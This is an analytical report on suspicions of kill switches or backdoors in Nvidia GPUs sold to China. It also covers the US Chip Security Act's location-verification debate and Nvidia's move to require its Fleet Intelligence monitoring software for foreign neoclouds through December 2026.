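The trackers that US authorities hid in some shipments gave Chinese buyers a more concrete reason for suspicion. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which carries the full Reuters report of 13 August, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Agents sometimes install such devices with a judge's warrant and sometimes with only administrative approval, and the manufacturer may not know. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia declined to comment.

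A tracker of this kind is a separate device, added after the chip is made, that reports the location of the box or server. It does not need a connection to the GPU, and nothing in the Reuters report suggests that these trackers could read the GPU's data or switch it off. Resellers can also remove them. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and US prosecutors quoted a message in which one alleged smuggler was told to "look for it carefully".

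A location function in the chip's circuitry would be in every chip of that design, and nobody could remove it with hand tools. A tracker found in one Dell server is therefore not evidence for or against a backdoor in the H20.

Hidden trackers still matter to a buyer who wants a trustworthy machine, because agents who can open a crate and put a tracker inside a server could put something more harmful there. Documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described NSA staff intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance implants before sending it on.

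### What a buyer can inspect

A Chinese company with a rack of H20s can partly check Nvidia's denial by monitoring what the machines do, reading much of their software and cutting a few chips open.

| What the buyer examines | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Unexplained messages to or from a server | A function that stays silent until someone triggers it |
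| Drivers and firmware files | Suspicious commands, or unexplained changes between versions | Code in encrypted files or in the chip's permanent memory, and any future update |
| Behaviour under test | Undocumented commands and odd failures | A response to a secret trigger |
| Physical samples | Extra components and, with enough work, individual circuits | The purpose of a circuit, and differences in chips that nobody opened |

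Network traffic is the easiest thing to check. A data-centre GPU normally connects to outside networks through a server and network equipment that the owner controls, so the owner can record the traffic or disconnect the system from the internet. This is a fairly good defence against spyware, which has to send its information out. A designer could disguise a short report as ordinary encrypted traffic, such as a software update check, but the owner could block that too.

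It is a poorer defence against a kill switch, because a dormant switch sends no traffic. The switch might not need a message from the internet either. A timer could set it off, or an unusual sequence of numbers in a file the owner loads onto the chip.

Firmware is harder to inspect. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of part of its Linux driver, the software through which a server's operating system controls the GPU. But firmware handles much of the chip's management, and Nvidia distributes it only as binary files. An analyst can translate these files back into instructions and work out what they do, though this takes a long time and is impossible for any part that stays encrypted.

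Attestation can expose an intruder who has replaced the firmware, but it can't prove to a buyer who suspects Nvidia that the firmware is safe, because the signature comes from Nvidia. Nvidia also keeps the signing keys, so a chip that passed every test could later accept a validly signed but malicious update. The owner could refuse all updates, but would then miss Nvidia's later fixes for ordinary bugs.

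### Opening the chip

A laboratory inspects a chip's circuits by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and reconstructing how the parts connect. The H100, from the same generation as the H20, has 80 billion transistors.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried an easier version of this task in 2023. A second team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the hardware. The researchers then compared the files with images of the chips. They found 37 of the changes but also had about 500 false alarms. All three changes they missed were on the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process.

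This is encouraging for a manufacturer that wants to know whether a factory has tampered with its design. A Chinese buyer of an H20 has a much harder job, because the chip was made with a process several generations newer and the buyer has no design files to compare it with. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory had built what Nvidia designed. If Nvidia had put the backdoor in the design, the inspectors would have to understand the circuit well enough to recognise it. The examination also destroys the sample, so they would have to assume that the remaining chips were the same.

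### Why a clean test is not proof

One successful test can show that a backdoor exists. If investigators sent an H20 a particular message and it shut down, others could repeat the experiment, and the result would be strong evidence against Reber's denial. A test that finds nothing rules out only the messages investigators tried, under the conditions they used.

Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who could try a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all on one chip, or seven months with a thousand chips. For a 128-bit number, one chip would need roughly 10²² years. Testers would do better to look for the circuit or code that recognises the number, but they would then face the difficulties of reading firmware and silicon.

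Publishing the design would help, but it might not be enough. Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, was an official American standard that anyone could read. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might also hold a secret number that made the output predictable, but they couldn't show that anyone did. Suspicion became much stronger in 2013, when journalists published leaked NSA documents. According to CPO Magazine's article on Nvidia, the NSA had reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the method. RSA denied knowingly adding a backdoor. The best evidence came from documents, and inspecting the standard alone would probably never have settled the matter.

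### Ordinary flaws and deliberate access

Researchers have found security flaws in Nvidia's products. In July 2025, the month of the CAC's summons, the security company Wiz described a bug in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that lets isolated programs share a GPU. A malicious program could use the bug to break out of its isolation and take over the server. The same month, University of Toronto researchers showed that they could corrupt data in the memory of an Nvidia workstation GPU by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. Changing a single bit could make an AI model almost useless.

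Neither discovery supports the CAC's suspicion. Wiz's bug was in software outside the chip, and Nvidia patched it. The Toronto attack exploits a physical weakness of memory chips, and Nvidia recommended turning on error correction to counter it. Neither flaw gave Nvidia or the US government access that an attacker with the same knowledge would lack.

A deliberate backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a mistake or a leftover test feature. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented key that unlocked protected functions in a chip with military uses. They called it a backdoor, but the manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing one and pointed to an internal test facility. The researchers had good evidence that the access existed, but much less evidence of why it was there.

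Convincing evidence of intent on Nvidia's part would be something like a secret credential that only the company or an agency held, code with no plausible purpose except remote disabling, or an internal document describing the plan. Another driver bug wouldn't be enough. Neither would Fleet Intelligence, the location-checking software that TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* covered in November 2026, because Nvidia has announced it publicly.

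### The evidence up to December 2026

CPO Magazine noted in August 2025 that the public had seen no evidence of a kill switch or deliberate backdoor in an Nvidia GPU, and no government, company or researcher appears to have published any in the 16 months since. The CAC asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). It doesn't seem to have announced what it received or concluded, though its review of Micron took less than two months.

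The CAC's silence is some evidence for Nvidia's denial. Beijing had a strong motive to publish a finding, which would have embarrassed Washington and helped Huawei, and Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to examine. The later H200 approvals also support the denial, since a backdoor in the H20's hardware would quite likely be in other Hopper chips. But an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep quiet to protect its methods, and the CAC may have preferred to leave the accusation open as leverage.

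A 2022 theft provides a little more evidence. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia and published some of it, including source code. Nobody is known to have found a plan for a kill switch in it, but the theft came before the H20, and the hackers published only part of what they claimed to have. Criminals also used two stolen Nvidia certificates to make malware look like genuine Windows drivers. Those weren't the keys that protect GPU firmware, but their theft shows why a buyer might worry about Nvidia's security as well as its intentions.

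This evidence makes it fairly unlikely that the GPUs contain a crude backdoor, one that sends out data or responds to a simple command. It is much weaker evidence against a well-hidden switch reserved for a war.

Nvidia could have reduced that uncertainty, but it has offered little evidence beyond its own statements. It does not appear to have followed up Reber's call for independent validation with an outside examination of its GPU designs for hidden controls, or to have invited the CAC to choose a laboratory for one. The published driver code and attestation tools are useful, but they don't cover the parts a suspicious government would most want to see.

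The Chinese company Huawei once opened its products to much more scrutiny than Nvidia has. From 2010 it paid for a centre in England where security-cleared staff examined the source code of the equipment it sold to British phone networks. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. The following year the board reported serious flaws, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks anyway, after new American sanctions disrupted the company's supply of chips.

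A similar centre for Nvidia would also have to give Chinese inspectors detailed designs of an advanced GPU. Nvidia would be reluctant to risk those designs reaching Huawei, and probably couldn't share them without an American export licence. Both governments might accept a laboratory in a third country, but it would still have to examine every new firmware release, because approval of one version wouldn't show that the next was safe.

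## The response in Washington and among policy analysts

Most supporters of the Chip Security Act agreed with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches, but said the bill would not require them. The debate in Washington has since been mainly about location checks, which Reber never mentioned. People disagree about whether the checks would work and whether foreign customers would keep buying chips that had them.

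### Supporters accept the objection to kill switches

Reber had written that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that location checks would meet this standard because the chip's owner would control the software for a ping-based check. The group said the software would run separately from the customer's computing, much as temperature monitoring does.

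But if the owner controls the software, a smuggler who owns the chip can turn off the check. The check would still have some value, because a chip that stops responding attracts attention, and the law could require the exporter to explain why it stopped. This is closer to Reber's "knowledge and consent" than a kill switch is, since nobody could force the chip to respond, although an owner who refused could expect an investigation.

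On privacy, the group says companies would keep the location data and tell officials only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That was true of the 2025 texts, but the stricter reporting rule that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would also have brought some innocent data centres to officials' attention. The group adds that Nvidia already encourages customers to record each GPU's power use, which could reveal when they train AI models. But customers collect those readings for their own purposes, and a foreign government might well object more to a rough location that American law demands than to detailed readings that stay in its own data centre.

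The Action Fund's claim that a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres) looks optimistic. One server could establish that only if the reply came back within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it, so the server would have to be very near the data centre.

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) claims only country-level precision, which is safer. Dorsey argues that Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service and that only a requirement to use it is missing. The commentary compares chips with pizza deliveries and Uber rides, which anyone can track by phone. The comparison obscures the main difficulty, which is that smugglers, unlike drivers, have every reason to conceal what is being tracked. Dorsey's more modest claim, that checks would make smuggling costlier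 and easier to detect, doesn't depend on the comparison. Dorsey also acknowledges that the Commerce Department could require further mechanisms later, a power the Action Fund doesn't discuss in its reply to Nvidia.

Other supporters care mainly about China. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from a group that lobbies for hawkish foreign policy, urged the committee's members to vote for the bill because China had repeatedly smuggled chips to power its AI models. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* made the same argument. These groups have little in common with AI safety campaigners except their support for this bill, which helps explain why it has support in both parties.

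### The industry's case against a mandate

Trade groups have mostly made practical objections. In July 2025, shortly before Reber's post, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated.

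The Action Fund replied that the trade groups had set an impossible condition by asking for proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale", because nobody would deploy it globally unless required to. The complaint is fair, though working prototypes on a few H100s can't show how often honest data centres would fail a check. Officials could find out by starting with a few countries, which the June 2026 text would allow. The trade groups also said that many data centres keep their chips off the internet. The Action Fund had a better answer to this objection, because the bill accepts inspections and company certifications at such sites.

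The two sides also disagreed about the original 180-day deadline. Some critics said it was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch discussed earlier, told Transformer that the key needed for location checks was already in Nvidia's processors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The critics' estimate was for new circuits, while the institute's was for a firmware update. Even six months would have used up the whole 180 days, and the drafters later extended the deadline to a year.

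John Neuffer, the chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), made the best-known objection in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he said the association could not support "blanket mandates" for untested and "potentially infeasible" mechanisms. He was referring to "on-chip mechanisms", though journalists have quoted "potentially infeasible" as a judgement on the bill's tracking requirements in general. The bill as introduced could have led to a mandate for on-chip mechanisms, but Huizenga's August 2025 amendment had already ruled out compulsory hardware-based verification, and inspectors can check chips against a list of serial numbers without any such mechanism. Neuffer's other objection, that rushed security features could damage global trust in American chips, applies to more of the bill.

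Official figures don't settle the argument about cost, because they leave out the location checks that chip companies complain about paying for. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate for the committee's version, put the government's share at about $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten more staff at BIS. It also put the cost of the bill's one mandate on private companies at under $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law. That mandate applies only to companies that don't need an export licence and would require them to give the Commerce Department information on request. The office didn't count the location checks as a mandate, because nobody has a right to an export licence and the government may attach conditions to one.

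The budget office also expected officials to deny more export licences if the bill passed. This seems to conflict with the supporters' argument that verification would increase exports, although both could happen if Washington used the checks to allow more exports to countries it now restricts.

Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology made that argument in a letter to congressional leaders in June 2026. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals" and access to new markets, according to Perlo (2026) in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The companies presumably hope to sell the checks, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what chip buyers want. Their view of feasibility is more useful, because one of them, GeoComply, verifies users' locations for the BBC and the betting company FanDuel, some of whose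 users have a reason to lie about where they are.

### Analysts who shared Nvidia's worries

Reber had warned only briefly that built-in controls would reduce trust in American technology. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, expanded on this point in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in DQ India shortly before the committee considered the bill.

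Flynn notes that friendly governments already have doubts about American technology. Some are replacing American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain products from government use. Flynn argues that a law requiring tracking would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over everything built on American chips. Chinese companies would then advertise their products as "tracking-free", and some buyers would accept slower chips for what they saw as more privacy.

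Flynn calls the allies' existing concerns "unfounded", so the argument doesn't depend on the checks being dangerous. Showing that pings can't read anybody's data wouldn't refute it, because mistaken fears can still put buyers off. The argument is also hard to test, since a country might instead turn to Huawei over price, supply or a quarrel with Washington. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind its American competitors in both quality and scale. The think tank CSIS made a similar argument about trust in its comparison with the Clipper chip.

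Flynn accepts that companies can have "valid commercial reasons" to verify locations but objects to a government mandate. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia has since made its own software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which is consistent with Flynn's distinction between a company's decision and a government's. Foreign customers may not find that distinction very reassuring when Nvidia is under pressure from Congress.

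Flynn also objected to workload verification, writing that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring it. The May 2025 bills did so, but Huizenga's August amendment did not, so Flynn was reading either the older text or a later draft that had restored the idea. The concern is reasonable, because a customer who accepts a chip reporting its approximate location might not accept reports on the customer's work.

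Flynn's alternative is to give BIS more money and staff. Transformer also described the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Investigators can trace money and shell companies, which a ping can't do, but they would still have to learn which chips had gone missing. The two measures would probably work better together than alone.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, questioned the bill for a different reason. He accepted that smuggling was a serious problem, but told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and he thought that might soon change. Chris Miller, who wrote a well-known history of the chip industry, saw the White House moving towards protecting American companies' market share instead. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to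 China partly supported their view. It also reduced the incentive to smuggle H200s, but not the more powerful Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

### What Foster says Nvidia told him

Foster told MIT Technology Review in a November 2026 interview that Nvidia had privately said it could meet the bill's requirements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster is the only source for this claim, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

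The remark is vague even if Foster remembers it correctly, because the bill accepts inspections and certifications as well as pings, and a company could be confident about only some of these. The Semiconductor Industry Association also represents AMD and other chip makers, which may find the checks harder to add, so the remark doesn't show that the association was being dishonest.

According to MIT Technology Review, the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". If that quotation is accurate, Foster's account adds less than it first seems to, and Nvidia's disagreement with Congress was about whether the law should require the checks.

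Foster said he never asked Nvidia's representatives why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily. The answer might have shown whether Nvidia was worried about the cost, its customers, or giving Congress something to make compulsory. The magazine also cited a September publication from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found pings to be the most cost-effective of the bill's options.

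Foster's plans for next year are more awkward for the bill's supporters. He told the magazine that he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and that a chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. The Action Fund can truthfully say that the present bill doesn't require a kill switch, but one of the bill's leading sponsors wants to follow it with a control that could keep a chip out of use. Nvidia's defenders fear roughly this progression. Congress would have to pass the stricter bill separately, and Foster's Republican partners may not want it.

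### Huang's statements on smuggling

Nvidia's position on smuggling and what it was willing to say about location checks both changed considerably between the bill's introduction and December 2026.

| Date | On smuggling | On location checks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion | Nvidia had said that it could not track its products after sale |
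| October 2026 | Nvidia called the diversion found so far "insignificant" | Nvidia would not say directly whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testified that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips | Huang testified that Fleet Intelligence would help "detect and prevent chip smuggling" |

Huang's remark in May 2025 was hard to defend even when he made it. The New York Times had reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold banned H100s, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for China. Foster told Reuters that month that there were credible reports of smuggling, some of them not yet public. Huang may have meant that Nvidia had found no proof of its own, but his claim was much broader.

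By October 2026 Nvidia had gone from claiming there was no diversion to claiming there was very little. In a statement to MIT Technology Review, it described the diversion that governments and journalists had found as "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. But smugglers try to avoid detection, so the known cases are only a minimum. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Perlo notes that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. Dorsey treats that figure as money made from smuggling, although it comes from charges, not a conviction.

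Congress was investigating Nvidia by the time Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading the public and investors with his earlier denials. According to Mollman, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, had not diverted them to China. But Huang had earlier denied that there was evidence of any diversion, and his opinion of one customer can't justify that broader denial.

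Huang also told the committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman, he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see some of the boxes. The sales stopped about a month after Huang's "no evidence" remark and two months before Reber's post. Nvidia had therefore already dropped a customer that seemed to be hiding hardware when Reber published his arguments against built-in controls, which didn't mention smuggling. The timing doesn't prove that anyone at Nvidia knew of smuggling in May.

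Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang thought the smuggling happened after computer makers had bought Nvidia's chips and built them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He told senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the difficulty was that the final users were "not my customers".

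Huang may be right about where the smuggling happens, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. But his explanation strengthens the case for location verification. If chips disappear after several resales, Nvidia could miss the smugglers even if it vetted its own customers perfectly, while a check that works through the chip would apply to whoever held it.

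Huang also worded his written assurance carefully. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. That would still be true if some customers had deceived Nvidia.

On location checks, Huang told the senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. A supporter of the bill could respond that the customers who refuse an optional check are the ones most worth checking, while Flynn could cite Huang's statement as a sign of the lost sales that the industry has predicted. Huang's written statement said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with the government, which could mean sharing information without a mandate. He also announced that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him. Reber held that post when he wrote the August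 2025 statement.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening remarks that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The bill would barely address this problem, because location checks would not detect remote use.

### The bill's progress to December 2026

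The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that afternoon, reported a voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. Perlo and The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* both reported a 42–0 vote. All of them could be right, because House committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded one afterwards. Either way, there is no sign of organised opposition on the committee.

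Huizenga said that day that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and "industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He and Moolenaar presented it as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. This was a sensible way to seek White House support, though the plan had only recommended exploring location checks with industry.

By June the full House had not voted and the Senate's version had hardly moved, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item citing several unnamed sources, senators put the Chip Security Act into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for the debate. They also added the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip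 sales to China and ban sales of Blackwells there for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

The AI Overwatch Act would partly address Winter-Levy's doubt. Location checks lose much of their purpose if a president can approve the sale of the same chips, and a ban written into law would make approval harder while it remained in force.

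The package stalled on 14 July, when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. The administration had not yet stated a public view of the three proposals.

Scott, whose committee oversees export controls in the Senate, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), published the same day, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. A day later, Faisal reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still need to vote on the agreement.

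Trump's position was less clear. Two days before the Senate hearing, he played down new curbs on Blackwell exports and said of Huang that "we have to let him get back to business" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). After the hearing, a White House spokesman told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". Neither statement commits Trump to signing or vetoing a requirement for location checks. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending that comes with it.

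## Nvidia's software alternative, from optional tool to requirement

While Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, Nvidia announced that it would require software-based location checks for some of its customers. Reber had recommended such software in August 2025 as the responsible alternative to controls built into chips, but he had defended it partly on the grounds that it was optional.

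### What Reber asked of software

Reber rejected "find my phone" as a model for a GPU kill switch because the phone's owner controls that feature, whereas he compared a kill switch to a parking brake controlled by the car dealer. He approved of software that is optional and open, and that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. He also wrote that such software helps customers get the most from their systems, so presumably it should benefit whoever installs it.

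The phone comparison also fails for a reason he doesn't give. It makes sense to let phone owners control the feature, since they are the ones who want to find a lost phone. When a GPU is smuggled, Nvidia and the US government are the ones looking for it, and a feature that the holder can turn off won't help them much.

The line between software and hardware is less clear than Reber suggests. Owners can't replace Nvidia's signed firmware with their own version, even though it is software. The hardware attestation key in a GPU does nothing until a program requests a signature. A driver would also object just as much if the dealer controlled the parking brake through an app the driver couldn't delete. A bad control is harder to remove or repair in hardware, which is a good reason to prefer software. But much of Reber's objection is to someone other than the owner holding the control, and software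 can allow that too.

### What the customer installs and what it collects

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program, the agent, that the customer installs on each server, and a service hosted by Nvidia that receives the agent's reports, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* guide. An administrator with full rights over the server must install the agent and then enrol the server with a token, a kind of password generated on Nvidia's website. The server appears on the customer's dashboard one to five minutes later, and the customer can revoke the token, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

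The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use, workload and errors. It also records the state of the server's processor, disks and network, and the versions of its software. NVIDIA says the agent collects only "machine telemetry and state data", which would exclude the customer's files and AI models.

The tool can't disable a GPU, at least as Nvidia has published it. Nvidia's *Architecture* document shows data passing from the GPU through its driver to the agent, which can display it, save it to a file or send it elsewhere. It shows no route for commands from the agent to the GPU. 3DTested pointed out that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs even if the service revealed some in China.

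Customers can check much of this themselves because Nvidia has released the agent's code under a licence that lets anyone read and change it. A company worried about a hidden command can search for one before installing anything, which matters because a malicious program installed with administrator rights could do a great deal of damage. However, Nvidia does not describe the service that receives the data as open source, and one of the packages required by NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* instructions has "proprietary" in its name.

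### How the tool confirms a GPU's identity

Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs by attestation, using keys already on the chip. NVIDIA describes the process in its announcement of the tool's general release in May 2026:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its current state.
2. The measurements are signed using certificates stored on the GPU, which lead back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service over a secure connection.
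4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
5. It reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result on the customer's dashboard.

The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it.

The identity check covers only Nvidia's newer GPUs, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool can monitor the temperature and workload of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but it doesn't verify their identity. This limit seems to come from the service, because Hopper chips can already sign attestation reports for confidential computing. The limit excludes a lot of valuable hardware, including the H100s reportedly on sale in Shenzhen.

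### How the tool estimates a GPU's location

Nvidia has published much less about location. Its user guide describes no way of measuring it. Customers can sort their servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country, but they assign the servers themselves, so a customer could list a machine in Shenzhen under Singapore.

In December 2025, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relayed a Reuters report that the software estimates a GPU's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as services that look up the location of an internet address, which usually get the country right. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software would help indicate which country a chip was operating in.

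*Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes an optional check that compares a chip's response times with expected ones. This may be weaker than the ping-based check in the Chip Security Act, in which a fast signed reply puts a firm limit on how far the chip can be from the server. By slowing the replies, an owner might make a chip match the delays expected from a country further away.

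Nvidia also doesn't explain in its guides whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If ordinary software on the server sends the reply instead, the delay locates the server, and the GPU could be somewhere else.

A well-designed check would be accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would still easily distinguish Singapore from China.

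### Who sees the results

Nvidia runs the service that receives the results, and the customer sees them on its dashboard. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also says it will gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all its customers' machines to help predict failures.

The user guide describes no direct access for BIS. A customer can download an inventory report and give it to an auditor, but the report is a CSV file, which anyone can edit. An auditor who suspected the customer would want to see the live dashboard or get the records from Nvidia.

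### December 2025: an optional service for busy data centres

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 under a headline that began with "Opt-In". The tool would help data centres save energy, find hot spots and replace failing parts before they broke. The post does not mention smuggling or location verification. Its closest reference to either is that customers can group machines by physical location.

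Nvidia repeated its August denial with one change. Instead of denying spyware, it wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The word "hardware" matters because Nvidia was about to offer tracking in software. The new wording is more precise than "spyware" and answers the CAC's complaint about tracking more directly, but it does not cover what an optional program might report.

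Journalists connected the tool to smuggling. Wccftech presented it as a response to the problem and reported that Nvidia had already demonstrated the location feature in private. Nvidia may have had commercial reasons to leave smuggling out of its own post, since a customer is more likely to install a program that prevents breakdowns than one that helps the American government find missing chips. The monitoring features also seem useful in themselves. Nvidia developed the tool with feedback from early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, so some cloud companies tried it long before anyone required them to.

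### November 2026: the requirement

The first sign that the software was becoming mandatory came in early November 2026. Computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

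Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, placed the announcement just before Huang's appearance in Congress. Martin reported that Huang had been back as chief executive for only a week, after resigning over his relationship with a former executive of a company that US officials were investigating for smuggling GPUs. The timing suggests Nvidia wanted something to offer the senators, though it had evidently been tightening the rules in Southeast Asia for some weeks.

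Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the estimated 140,000 that smugglers took to China in 2024. The company did not say how many of the 100,000 belonged to foreign neoclouds, or how many were new enough for attestation.

The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a foreign university or manufacturer that buys GPUs for its own use appears to be exempt, as does an American company with a data centre in Malaysia. A reseller that never rents out computing power isn't a neocloud either.

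### What happens to a customer that refuses

Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the requirement. The announcement gives no starting date or penalty and doesn't specify whether neoclouds must enrol GPUs they already own.

The best evidence of how Nvidia might enforce a requirement is the Southeast Asian rule, under which a provider that doesn't register can't become an official partner. Nvidia could do the same elsewhere, or refuse to supply more chips. Losing that supply would be a serious threat to a company whose business is renting out Nvidia's latest products. The threat would be harder to carry out against a neocloud that buys its servers from another manufacturer, because Nvidia would need that manufacturer to refuse as well. In either case, the neocloud's existing GPUs would keep working, because the tool can't stop them.

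Export licences might be a stronger incentive. Martin reports that rules BIS issued in November require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also called the new compliance measures "another hurdle" for honest customers. Nvidia hasn't said that BIS will make the tool a condition of a licence, but an exporter could reasonably expect using it to help.

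### Whether Nvidia contradicted itself

The table applies the conditions in Reber's post to the tool, both as Nvidia first offered it and as foreign neoclouds will have to use it.

| Reber's condition | December 2025 | Foreign neoclouds under the new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Yes | No |
| Under the user's control | Yes | The customer still runs the software, but turning it off would presumably break the rule |
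| Open | Nvidia promised to publish the agent's code | Nvidia has published the agent's code, but apparently not the service's |
| Used with the customer's knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Used with the customer's consent | Yes | Yes, as a condition of doing business |

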